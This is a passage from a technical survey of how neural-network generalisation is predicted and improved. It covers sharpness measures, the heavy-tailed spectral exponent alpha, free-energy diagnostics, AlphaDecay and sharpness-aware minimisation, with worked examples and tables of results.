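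Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to causation by testing whether a measure still carried information about the generalisation gap when the values of any two hyperparameters were already known. Their best sharpness measure did, about as much as a hypothetical measure equal to the true gap plus noise of five percentage points. One or two hyperparameters are therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation, but the experiment varied seven, and three or more together still could.

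Training networks to be flat is also an imperfect test of whether flatness improves generalisation. Jiang and colleagues note that adding a penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, and that it could add nothing even if flatness matters, because ordinary training may already favour flat networks. If the penalty does improve generalisation, it is still hard to tell whether flatness was the reason. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found some cases where flatness provably implies generalisation and others where some of the flattest networks generalise badly. In some of the latter cases, algorithms that minimise sharpness still found networks that generalised well, so something other than flatness must have helped.

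For most practical decisions, measuring error on held-out data is better than measuring sharpness. If a network's true error is 10%, a test on 10,000 fresh examples estimates it with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, using one pass through those examples and no gradients. Measuring sharpness usually takes many passes through the training data and at best ranks networks, and checking whether that ranking is reliable requires the test errors of many networks. Dziugaite and colleagues, approaching the question from theory, also describe held-out error as a precise estimate of a network's risk, but add that it does not explain why the network generalises.

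Sharpness is more attractive when fresh labels are scarce. With only 100 test examples, the standard error is 3 percentage points, too large to separate networks that differ by one point. A sharpness measure validated on similar networks might separate them. It can also help when repeated use has made the test set unreliable. Sharpness is a poor substitute for labels when the concern is data unlike the training set, because it uses only the training loss, and in several of Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments sharper networks had lower error on such data. Even a few hundred labelled examples from the new source would be a better guide.

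## Judging a network from its weights alone

Measuring sharpness requires labelled training data, which practitioners often do not have. Many companies publish the weights of their language models but not the training data. Even when the data are public, running a diagnostic on all of them can take too much computation. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives both problems as reasons to look for diagnostics that need only the weights.

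The best-known diagnostic of this kind is the spectral exponent, alpha, which AlphaDecay uses to adjust weight decay. A short program can compute it for every layer without running the network on any data. Researchers disagree about how much it reveals. Two papers from autumn 2026 report results suggesting that alpha itself is a poor guide to which of two networks is more accurate, even though their titles contradict each other on whether data-free metrics work.

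### Computing alpha

If a layer's weights form a matrix W with N rows, its correlation matrix is WᵀW/N, and the eigenvalues of that matrix are the layer's weight spectrum. Each eigenvalue reflects how strongly the layer amplifies inputs in a particular direction.

In a large untrained layer, whose weights are independent random numbers, the eigenvalues fall within a band that random matrix theory predicts (the Marchenko–Pastur law). Training usually adds a tail of larger eigenvalues, as the layer comes to amplify some directions much more than others. If this tail follows a power law, the density of eigenvalues at a value λ is proportional to λ^(−α), where α is the exponent alpha. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues.

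He and colleagues compute alpha with the Hill estimator:

α = 1 + k / [ln(λ₁/λ₀) + ln(λ₂/λ₀) + … + ln(λₖ/λ₀)]

Here λ₁ to λₖ are the k largest eigenvalues, with k set to half the total number. The next largest, λ₀, marks where the tail starts.

Suppose a layer has the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. With k = 4, the cutoff λ₀ is 1, and the four logarithms are 1.386, 0.693, 0.405 and 0.182. They add up to 2.667, so alpha is 1 + 4/2.667 = 2.5. If the four largest eigenvalues were 1.2, 1.15, 1.1 and 1.05 instead, the logarithms would add up to only 0.466, and alpha would be 9.6.

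The estimate of alpha depends on the cutoff. With k = 6 in the first example, λ₀ is 0.5 and alpha drops to 1.9. WeightWatcher, the open-source tool used in most of this research, automatically chooses the cutoff that brings the fitted power law closest to the actual eigenvalues. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) moved the cutoff from the top 30% of eigenvalues to the top 5% in a typical trained network, and the estimate ranged from 1.47 to 1.87.

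Alpha depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, so it is unaffected by multiplying a whole layer by a constant, the kind of rescaling that makes plain sharpness unreliable. But rescaling individual neurons can change alpha even when the network's function stays the same. For example, if a layer of eight ReLU neurons has the identity as its weight matrix, every eigenvalue of WᵀW is 1 and alpha is infinite. Rescaling each neuron by its own factor turns these eigenvalues into the squares of the factors. With suitable factors, they become the eight numbers above and alpha becomes 2.5, although the network still computes the same function.

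### The claim about well-trained layers

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed the theory behind this use of alpha, which they call heavy-tailed self-regularisation, and Martin built WeightWatcher around it. Their central claim is that the layers of well-trained networks have alphas between about 2 and 6. According to Prakash and Martin (2026) in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, a layer with an alpha above 5 or 6 is close to random and has learned little, an alpha of 2 is ideal, and an alpha below 2 indicates overfitting. The upper limit is loose because it can depend on the shape of the matrix.

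Well-known networks tend to fall in this range. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) rejects the theory, but its measurements fit the pattern. The average alpha was 3.4 for the image classifier ResNet34, 4.3 for a vision transformer, and 3.9 and 4.8 for the language models GPT-2 and Pythia-1B.

Alpha can also reveal changes during a single run that training accuracy does not show. Prakash and Martin trained a small network on part of MNIST for 10 million steps without weight decay. It soon fitted the training data perfectly, but its test accuracy stayed low for a long time before rising sharply, a delayed improvement called grokking. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. Alpha, averaged over two layers, was 4.0 before the rise, 2.9 at the peak and 1.1 after the fall.

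A second experiment, with a small transformer learning modular addition, also ended in a collapse, but alpha rose. Almost the whole spectrum followed a power law in that network, which made the fit unreliable. A practitioner watching for a falling alpha, as seen in the MNIST run, would have missed this collapse. Prakash and Martin treat alpha as a secondary signal. For their main signal, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and check whether any eigenvalue still lies far outside the random band. Shuffling destroys the pattern of the weights but keeps their values, so such an eigenvalue usually points to a few abnormally large weights. Both collapsed networks had many such eigenvalues.

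### Resetting one layer at a time

A network with alphas between 2 and 6 may not be good, even if good networks usually have such alphas. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the link in both directions by altering only one layer of a trained network. They either reset the layer to the values it had before training or re-randomised it by drawing new values from the same distribution as those initial values.

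They first did this to 100 small ReLU networks, which had six layers of weights each and averaged 96.8% accuracy on MNIST. Before the changes, every layer had an average alpha between 3.8 and 4.8. Resetting the first layer lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, but resetting any other layer lowered it by only 1.4 to 7.0. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Yet both changes spread alpha over a similar wide range, mostly well above 6. Spearman's rank correlation between alpha and accuracy, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ, averaged −0.05.

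The larger networks gave similar results. Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomised each layer ten times, and the average rank correlation was 0.01 for ResNet34, −0.04 for the vision transformer, −0.04 for GPT-2 and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large. Many layers could be re-randomised with little loss of accuracy. In the vision transformer, re-randomising one of the matrices that feed the attention mechanism lowered accuracy from 79.1% to an average of 77.8%, although the new matrices had an average alpha of 18. Pythia-1B's developers published its starting weights, so its layers could also be reset. Every altered layer had an alpha outside the 2 to 6 range. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 47.7% to an average of between 32% and 43%, depending on the type of layer.

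Some layers have a "good" alpha, between 2 and 6, before any training. This was true of about 17% of 10,000 freshly initialised layers with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. The share was 6% for a layer from ResNet34 and 8% for one from the vision transformer.

In a last experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues held alpha fixed during training. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and Σ holds the stretching factors, whose squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The team fixed Σ to give every layer an alpha in a chosen range and trained only U and V. They found no meaningful difference in test accuracy between the ranges 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20, with ten networks in each. They concluded that good performance does not require an alpha between 2 and 6.

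### How much the resets prove

These experiments are less decisive than the title suggests. Unlike the rescalings in the sharpness debate, resetting a layer doesn't preserve the network's function exactly. In the best case, the fourth layer of the MNIST networks, the altered network agreed with the original on about 97% of test images. Its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but this raised the error rate by over 40%, from 3.2% to 4.6%.

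The near-zero correlation in the small networks is also unsurprising. The reset values and the re-randomised values come from the same distribution and so have the same typical spectra, which means no measure of one layer's spectrum could distinguish them. A layer still works with its reset values because the rest of the network trained alongside those particular starting values, but it does not work with fresh ones. This is a limitation of judging layers in isolation, and it would hold even if alpha were an excellent way to compare normally trained networks.

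A defender of alpha could add that it describes the altered layers correctly, since a reset layer is untrained and the theory predicts an alpha of 11 or 20 for such a layer. The experiment shows that a network may not need all of its layers to be trained. This matters more for methods that use alpha to decide which layers to prune than for someone choosing between two finished models.

The average alpha over all layers, which people often use to compare models, is also bad at separating harmless changes from serious ones. In the MNIST networks it was about 4.2. A randomly initialised layer of the same size has an alpha of about 11, so replacing the fourth layer would raise the average only to about 5.4. That is still in the good range, whether the replacement is a harmless reset or a re-randomisation that reduces the network's accuracy to chance. WeightWatcher would flag the fourth layer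 in both cases but would not show which one was serious. However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce either network.

The fixed-alpha experiment is more relevant to whole models, but it used only MNIST, and the method lowered accuracy. The networks with alphas from 18 to 20 averaged 90.2%, and the other two groups did about as well, while ordinary training reached 96.8%. The experiment therefore could not have detected an effect of alpha that was limited to the last few points of accuracy.

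Better evidence comes from networks that trained normally in other respects. In a separate experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues started with all the stretching factors equal to 1 and trained U, Σ and V together. These networks reached 97.5% on MNIST with an average alpha of 34, so a good network can have an alpha far outside the range. Training only U and V, with Σ fixed at its starting value, gave 95.5%. Learning the spectrum therefore removed over 40% of the remaining errors without bringing alpha anywhere near 6.

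Loftus reports the opposite case, a bad network with a good alpha. A network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels memorised them and scored 9.9% on the test set, no better than chance. Its first layer had an alpha of 3.5, compared with 2.1 when the network was trained on the true labels. Both values fall within the fixed range from 2 to 6, so checking alpha against that range would not have distinguished the two networks.

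The tails also may not be power laws at all. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the power law with other distributions, such as the log-normal. The alternatives fitted better in every layer of their small networks. In the five larger networks, most comparisons were inconclusive, but the power law did not fit significantly better than the log-normal in any layer. Alpha can still summarise how uneven the large eigenvalues are, but these results weaken the case for giving special meaning to a value such as 2.

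### A formula for the final layer

A month before this challenge, Wilson and colleagues, who include Mahoney, had tried to put data-free diagnostics on a firmer statistical footing. They start from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets given the features that reach the final layer, averaged over all the final-layer weights one might have drawn before training. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, and a lower value should mean better features. Under certain assumptions, the part that differs between networks depends only on the final layer's trained weights:

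F = ½ [qA − ln G + ln(2π/q)]

A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. The number q expresses how small the weights were expected to be before training. To compare finished networks, Wilson and colleagues set q to 1/A, which minimises F. F is then ½ ln(A/G) plus a constant. For the eight eigenvalues in the earlier example, A is 1.41 and G is 1.07, so ½ ln(A/G) is 0.14. It would be zero if all eight were equal.

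A perfectly even spectrum, the opposite of a heavy-tailed one, therefore gets the best possible score. Wilson and colleagues point out that a trained network must also fit its data, which generally rules out the most even spectra. Even so, their formula is no reason to prefer an alpha near 2.

The derivation assumes a squared-error loss and a final layer that fits the training targets exactly with the smallest possible weights. It also assumes the networks being compared share the same training data. Image classifiers and language models normally train with a different loss, and large language models generally don't fit their training data exactly, so experiments have to show whether the formula is useful for these models.

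Wilson and colleagues applied the formula to pretrained ImageNet classifiers from torchvision, a public library. Its output had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy, in the expected direction. That figure excludes vision transformers and networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer, because the formula failed on both. There are plausible reasons for the failures, but a convincing test would choose the exclusions in advance and use new models.

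They also tested alpha and the squared weight norm. These are the rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy, where the theory predicts negative values for all three measures:

| Networks | Free energy | Squared weight norm | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older versions of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.88 | 0.54 |
| Current networks without dropout, excluding vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
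| Current networks with dropout before the final layer | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Alpha never predicted accuracy well in the expected direction, and in three of the four groups a higher alpha went with higher accuracy. The weight norm predicted accuracy very well on the older networks, which provided much of the early evidence for data-free diagnostics, but its correlation changed sign on the current ones. The free energy also had the wrong sign on the older networks, mainly because the VGG models use dropout.

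For language models, the correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.66 across six sizes of Pythia and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With so few models, correlations at least this strong in either direction would appear about 18% of the time for Pythia and 10% of the time for Qwen even if free energy had nothing to do with accuracy. Larger models in a family also tend to score higher, so the number of weights is an obvious alternative predictor, and it requires no data either. A useful spectral measure should provide information about accuracy beyond what the number of weights provides.

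The strongest-looking results come from following one network through training. For ResNet50 on two small-image datasets, Wilson and colleagues found a correlation above 0.92 between free energy and test error when they set q to 1/A at the epoch with the lowest test error and then kept it fixed. When they recalculated q at each epoch, the correlation was very poor. For a spectrum of fixed shape, free energy is lowest when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/q, so choosing q from the best epoch almost guarantees that the minimum falls at or near that epoch. They acknowledge that they tuned q after the fact and would need to derive it in advance before anyone could use the method to stop training. Their Pythia runs are better evidence because both ways of choosing q worked, with correlations above 0.96 for the two models in their main test.

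The MNIST networks with every stretching factor fixed at 1 are a small counterexample. Their final layers had perfectly even spectra, and so the lowest possible free energy when q = 1/A, yet they scored 95.5%, two percentage points below the networks that could learn uneven spectra.

### Detecting label noise and privacy risks

Alpha may be more useful for narrower questions. Loftus trained small networks on MNIST with 21 levels of label noise, from no random labels to all random labels, and used alpha in one middle layer to predict test accuracy. The predictions explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy at noise levels left out of the fit, compared with 14.9% for the best norm-based measure. A likely reason is that a real pattern takes up only a few directions in the weights, while memorising unrelated labels takes many and so makes the spectrum more even.

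The relationship was much weaker when the labels were clean and the training settings varied. Across 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, alpha explained 16.7% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 21.9% for the overall weight norm. All of these networks scored between 91.1% and 98.6%, so there was less variation to predict, but Loftus reports that alpha also predicted poorly on CIFAR-10, where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%. Alpha's predictive value, like that of sharpness, depends on which networks are compared.

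Alpha also needs calibration to work as a noise detector. Loftus trained networks at five known noise levels, fitted a line, and applied it to a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors. The estimate was off by 3 percentage points for labels with about 9% noise, and by 9 points for labels with about 40% noise. This could be a quick first check on a new dataset, but it requires training calibration networks on similar data, so in practice the method is not data-free.

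*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Secure research facilities test for this risk before they release a model, but the best attacks involve training dozens of extra networks. A measure computed from the weights could help them decide which models to test first.

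The experiment used 44 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 44 trained on Volkert, a table of numerical data. The most useful measure was the stable rank, the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Its rank correlation with the attack's overall success was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert, compared with 0.68 and 0.54 for the generalisation gap. Alpha's correlation was inconsistent, at −0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Volkert. The stable rank may simply reflect network size, since larger matrices tend to have higher stable ranks.

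Privacy auditors often care most about how many training-set members an attacker can identify with very few false positives. When Preen and Smith allowed only one false positive per thousand non-members, the correlation for stable rank was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on Volkert. Declaring a model safe because its stable rank is low could therefore be a serious mistake. Preen and Smith also used only one attack and didn't check their fitted predictions on new networks. At most, their results support using these measures to decide which models to attack first.

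### Using alpha to steer weight decay

AlphaDecay uses alpha during training, where it can be helpful even if it doesn't predict the accuracy of finished networks. Every 500 steps, He and colleagues reset the weight decay of each module (a weight matrix in the attention or fully connected parts of the model) to

base decay × [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (α − α_min) / (α_max − α_min)]

where α_min and α_max are the lowest and highest alphas in the model at that moment. With s₁ = 0.67 and s₂ = 5, suppose three modules have alphas of 2, 3 and 4. Their decay becomes 0.67, about 2.8 and 5 times the base value. In practice, the attention matrices that compare tokens with one another have the lowest alphas and so receive the weakest decay, while the fully connected modules receive the strongest.

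The following perplexities, where lower is better, use the best of three base values for each method:

| Model size | No decay | Uniform decay | AlphaDecay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 33.23 | 32.39 | 31.56 |
| 135 million | 24.60 | 22.99 | 22.55 |
| 350 million | 18.62 | 16.74 | 16.66 |
| 1 billion | 16.11 | 14.66 | 14.55 |

AlphaDecay did best at every size, but its advantage over uniform decay shrank from 2.6% for the smallest model to 0.5% and 0.8% for the two largest. In six repeats with different random seeds, whose perplexities match those of the 135-million-weight model, the gain was much larger than the random variation. He and colleagues report no such repeats for the larger models. The standard deviation across the repeats was 0.02 to 0.07 for these two methods, so the gain of 0.08 at 350 million weights could partly be luck.

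Most of the rule's multipliers are above one, so it usually raises total decay as well as redistributing it. The extra decay probably doesn't explain the improvement, because doubling uniform decay from its best setting raised the 1-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 14.66 to 15.36.

It is harder to tell whether the improvement depends on alpha. Adjusting decay by gradient size gave most of the gain in the 135-million-parameter model at one base value, and it also beat uniform decay at the other two. He et al. found that two measures of weight size beat uniform decay at the two lower base values. Alpha did best each time, but much of the benefit seems to come from uneven decay in general. They also cite earlier work that improved training by hand-tuning one decay value for attention and another for the fully connected modules.

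The theory doesn't explain why the form of the rule matters so much, either. In the 60-million-parameter model, replacing the linear rule with a square-root rule over the same range of multipliers reduced the gain from 0.82 to 0.06. If all that mattered were giving more decay to modules with higher alphas, both rules should have helped.

Two control experiments would help settle the matter, and He and colleagues report neither. One would start a new run with each module's decay fixed at its average from a finished AlphaDecay run. If the new run did equally well, there would be no need to keep measuring alpha. This seems quite possible, since recalculating alpha every 500 steps instead of every step made little difference.

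The other control would shuffle the decay values among modules of the same type in different layers, for example by giving one layer's fully connected module the value meant for another's. This keeps the split between attention and fully connected modules but removes the information alpha provides about individual layers. If the gain survived, a practitioner could drop alpha and tune a few decay values, one for each type of module. If the gain vanished, the result would be good evidence that alpha identifies which layers need more decay, though it still wouldn't show that alpha is a reliable way to compare finished networks.

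## Turning a measurement into a training penalty

AlphaDecay uses a measurement to adjust an existing penalty. A more direct approach is to put the measured quantity into the training objective, so that each step tends to reduce it. The best-studied example is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM improved many image classifiers, which suggested that flatness itself makes networks generalise better, but later experiments with language models weaken that conclusion. In one, SAM cut the top Hessian eigenvalue by three quarters and made the model slightly worse.

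### Building and tuning a penalty

A penalty needs a gradient, and many diagnostics don't have a useful one. An error count, for example, changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The trace of the Hessian is smooth, but penalising it means differentiating second derivatives at every step. One solution is to penalise the curvature of only the last layer, which has a simple formula. Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, tried the penalty

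R = ‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − Σp²)

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, h is the vector of activations entering that layer, and Σp² is the sum of the squared class probabilities. The last two factors are multiplied for each example and averaged over the batch.

A formula that takes less compute may not measure the same thing as the original diagnostic. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) reports such a problem with this formula. A classifier computes a score for each class, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, h is 1, and the rows of W are 1 and −1. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and ‖W‖² is 2. Adding 10 to both rows gives 11 and 9. The probabilities stay the same, but ‖W‖² becomes 202, so R is 101 times larger. One part of R's gradient grows by the same factor, so a penalised step now changes the predictions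 by a different amount. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing ‖W‖² solves this problem.

Opazo tested the effect on five CIFAR-10 classifiers by making a copy of each with the same predictions but an R 100 times larger. After one training step with R in the objective, some probabilities differed between original and copy by 0.99 or more. With the corrected formula, the differences were below 10⁻¹². The hundredfold increase was deliberately extreme. In five ordinary classifiers, R started only 10% to 12% above its corrected value, and weight decay reduced the excess. Still, the test takes little enough compute to run on any new penalty. Rescaled copies of a network can diverge even in ordinary training, so an unpenalised step from each copy is a useful baseline.

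Practitioners next choose the penalty coefficient, usually by trying several widely spaced values and comparing them on validation data. Foret and colleagues tried six strengths of SAM, from 0.01 to 0.5, using 10% of the training set for validation. The candidates should include zero, because the model may do best without a penalty. The learning rate and weight decay may also need retuning, both with and without the penalty.

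The comparison should also account for the extra computation. If a penalty doubles the computation per step, it needs to beat ordinary training with twice as many steps. Foret and colleagues trained their baselines for the same number of epochs as SAM and for twice as many, then kept the better score.

It is important to record both the penalised quantity and the held-out loss in runs with and without the penalty. If the held-out loss improves but the quantity barely changes, the improvement probably came from something else. If the quantity falls but the held-out loss rises, the penalty worked as designed but did not help.

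### Deriving sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss. Its objective is to choose w to minimise

max L(w + ε) over all perturbations ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The training objective is the ordinary loss L(w) plus a penalty equal to the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the weights w. This rise is a worst-case measure of sharpness. The radius ρ controls the strength of the penalty, as a coefficient would.

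Finding the worst perturbation exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates the loss near w by a straight slope:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε · ∇L(w)

On a straight slope, the worst perturbation of length ρ points directly uphill:

ε̂ = ρ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The remaining task is to reduce L(w + ε̂). Its exact gradient contains second derivatives, because ε̂ itself changes with w. Foret and colleagues drop those terms, which leaves a simple update:

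w ← w − η∇L(w + ε̂)

SAM computes the gradient on a batch, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, and computes the gradient again on the same batch. It then restores the original weights and updates them using the second gradient. Each step takes two gradient computations instead of one.

The two-weight network shows why this favours flat solutions. Suppose the target is 4 and the network outputs 4.8, either with weights (8, 0.6) or with both weights equal to about 2.19. The ordinary loss is 0.32 in both cases. With ρ = 0.1, the uphill move raises it to 1.28 for the lopsided pair but only 0.62 for the balanced pair.

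Near a minimum, but not exactly at it, SAM shrinks the difference w₁² − w₂² at a rate of at least about 2ρ² times its size, whereas unpenalised gradient descent preserves it. At ρ = 0.1, SAM balances this network's weights at least as fast as weight decay with c = 0.005.

SAM's early results on images were strong. Foret and colleagues used SAM to reduce the error of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%, and that of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. SAM also reduced sharpness. In another WideResNet, the top Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

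### A flatter language model with a higher loss

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, tested SAM on transformers trained to predict web text. Their baseline was AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, and they tuned ρ separately for each method and model size. These are their results for a model with 23.9 million weights, not counting its token embeddings:

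| Method | Evaluation loss | Top Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM produced by far the lowest top eigenvalue and the highest loss. Its loss was only 0.02 higher than AdamW's, but the difference is probably not due to chance, because Singh and colleagues report that results varied across random seeds only in about the fourth decimal place. SAM did best at 0.1, the smallest non-zero radius they tried, and quickly got worse at larger radii, so the best radius was zero, which means not using SAM.

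Their explanation starts from the two parts of the Hessian. For one example and a network with a single output f, the Hessian is

H = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f

Here ℓ is the loss as a function of the output, and ℓ′ and ℓ″ are its first and second derivatives. The first term, the output part, depends on the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. The second term, the function part, depends on ∇²f, the curvature of the network's function with respect to the weights.

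For a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss, ℓ″ equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A network can therefore reduce the output part by becoming more confident, whether or not its predictions are right.

The two-weight network illustrates this if its output for the input x = 1, w₁w₂, is the score for the correct class. With weights (1, 1), the score is 1, p is 0.73 and the output part's top eigenvalue, p(1 − p)(w₁² + w₂²), is 0.39. With weights (3, 3), the score is 9, p is 0.9999 and the eigenvalue is 0.002. The measured curvature falls by a factor of about 180, although the function is nine times steeper and no simpler.

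SAM can also speed up this growth in confidence. At weights (2, 2), p is 0.98 and the ordinary gradient pushes each weight upwards with a strength of 0.036. SAM's uphill move lowers the probability of the correct answer, which increases the error and therefore the second gradient. With ρ = 0.1, the push becomes 0.046, about 27% stronger.

Singh and colleagues split SAM's effect in the same way to see which part matters in real networks. SAM's gradient is approximately the ordinary gradient plus ρHu, where u is the unit vector pointing uphill. They measured how much each part of H contributed to ρHu during AdamW training. The two contributions were similar in size for most of training in vision transformers, but in language models the output part's contribution was much larger after the first few steps. The comparison included image datasets with very large numbers of classes, so vocabulary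 size is unlikely to fully explain this difference. The two contributions also tended to partly oppose each other, so reducing one could increase the other.

These measurements show that, in language models, SAM acts mainly through the output part. Singh and colleagues infer from the formula, not from a direct measurement, that SAM made the models overconfident. Comparing the models' calibration would test this more directly.

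### Removing the output route

Singh and colleagues designed Functional-SAM to keep only the function part. For two classes, the gradient on one example is (p − y)∇f, where y is 1 or 0 depending on the correct class. The factor p − y is the error in the prediction, and ∇f is the sensitivity of the output to each weight. SAM recomputes both at the perturbed weights. Functional-SAM keeps the original error and recomputes only the sensitivity:

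- SAM uses (p at w + ε̂, minus y) × (∇f at w + ε̂).
- Functional-SAM uses (p at w, minus y) × (∇f at w + ε̂).

In the two-weight example at (2, 2), Functional-SAM pushes each weight upwards with strength 0.035, slightly less than the ordinary gradient's 0.036, so it no longer speeds up the growth in confidence. Its code differs from SAM's by only a few lines.

The best-performing version also uses preconditioning. AdamW scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and preconditioned SAM scales the perturbation in a similar way. Singh and colleagues argue that this scaling also shifts the effect towards the function part, although their calculation uses a random-matrix model whose assumptions real networks don't fully meet.

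An experiment with 2 million weights separates the two changes. AdamW reached a loss of 3.90 and SAM 3.91. Preconditioning alone gave 3.89, the functional change alone gave 3.88, and both together gave 3.86. For larger models, Singh and colleagues tested the functional change only with preconditioning. These are the evaluation losses when they increased the amount of training data in proportion to model size:

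| Model size | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Failed | Failed | 2.61 |

The failed runs broke down numerically. In separate runs of 10,000 steps each, gradually increasing the radius prevented this. At 1.2 billion weights, SAM then matched AdamW's loss of 3.08, preconditioned SAM reached 3.07 and the functional version reached 3.05.

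The functional version beat AdamW at every size when both were trained for the same number of steps, but each of its steps requires about twice as much computation. After 10,000 steps, the model with 117.9 million weights had a loss of 3.28 with AdamW and 3.25 with the functional version. When AdamW was trained on roughly twice as much text, which makes the computation roughly equal, the loss fell to 3.12. Training for longer therefore seems a much better use of the extra computation when fresh text is available. The functional version may also more than double the training time. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts Functional-SAM at more than six times the training time of AdamW and twice the memory.

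It is also unclear whether Functional-SAM improved generalisation in the usual sense. Each batch of text was new, so the models had little chance to overfit, and the lower loss may mostly reflect more effective optimisation. Singh and colleagues expect larger gains when training repeats data or uses noisier text, but didn't test this.

The curvature measurements also do not explain which model was best. At 117.9 million weights, SAM had the highest loss despite having the lowest top eigenvalue (3.4, compared with 8.9 for the functional version and 9.3 for AdamW) and the lowest trace (2,236, compared with 2,791 and 3,299). The functional version had the lowest trace at 23.9 million weights, but the results at the larger size count against treating the trace as the right measure and the top eigenvalue as the wrong one.

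### Whether SAM works by finding flat solutions

In the two-layer networks that Wen and colleagues studied, SAM's success did not depend on flatness alone. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the first two. The networks trained on 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

For a network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), the flattest solutions provably generalise well given enough data, and SAM found one that did. With bias terms in the first layer, the network could memorise the data by using a separate neuron for each training example and outputting zero for everything else. This solution is as flat as any that fits the data, but it is useless on new inputs. In the experiment, SAM found a much flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay did, but the flatter network generalised much worse.

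Wen and colleagues then added a simplified form of layer normalisation. Solutions that memorised the training data and failed to generalise were still among the flattest, but SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly. Since equally flat solutions fail, something about the path of training must have led to one that generalised. However, these were very small networks trained on an artificial problem.

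SAM's update also only approximates its stated objective. Chen and Zhou point out in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) that SAM takes an uphill step, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the original weights. They argue that this works because the new gradient usually points more directly towards the highest loss nearby than the gradient at the original weights, so a step in the opposite direction moves away from that peak. Their plots of the loss around a ResNet-18 show that the approximation is often inaccurate and that its quality varies during training. In a simulated two-dimensional example, taking more uphill steps made the approximation worse.

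Chen and Zhou propose XSAM, which measures the loss in several directions and moves away from the one where it is highest. They report that it consistently outperforms SAM while adding only a few per cent to the training time, which suggests that following the objective more closely can help.

However, Foret and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of SAM's success may depend on the details of its approximation. When they restored the second-derivative terms that SAM drops, a WideResNet had a higher test error. Using five uphill steps instead of one found perturbations that raised the loss more, but left the CIFAR-10 error at 2.77% and reduced the CIFAR-100 error only from 16.72% to 16.60%. SAM also generalised better when they computed a separate perturbation for each small group of examples, even though this departs from the original objective of one worst-case perturbation for the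 whole training set.

### Controls for attributing a gain

If a network trained with a penalty beats one trained without it on fresh test data, that is good evidence that training with the penalty helped for that architecture, dataset and training setup. It is much weaker evidence that changing the penalised quantity caused the improvement, because the penalty also changed the gradients, the path of training and often the amount of computation. Additional controls can narrow down the cause.

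Han and colleagues ran several such controls for SAM, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. The figures are averages over the last 50 of 250 epochs and three random seeds:

| Method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.0002 | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| SAM with a random direction of equal length | 0.0002 | 99.0% | 76.5% |
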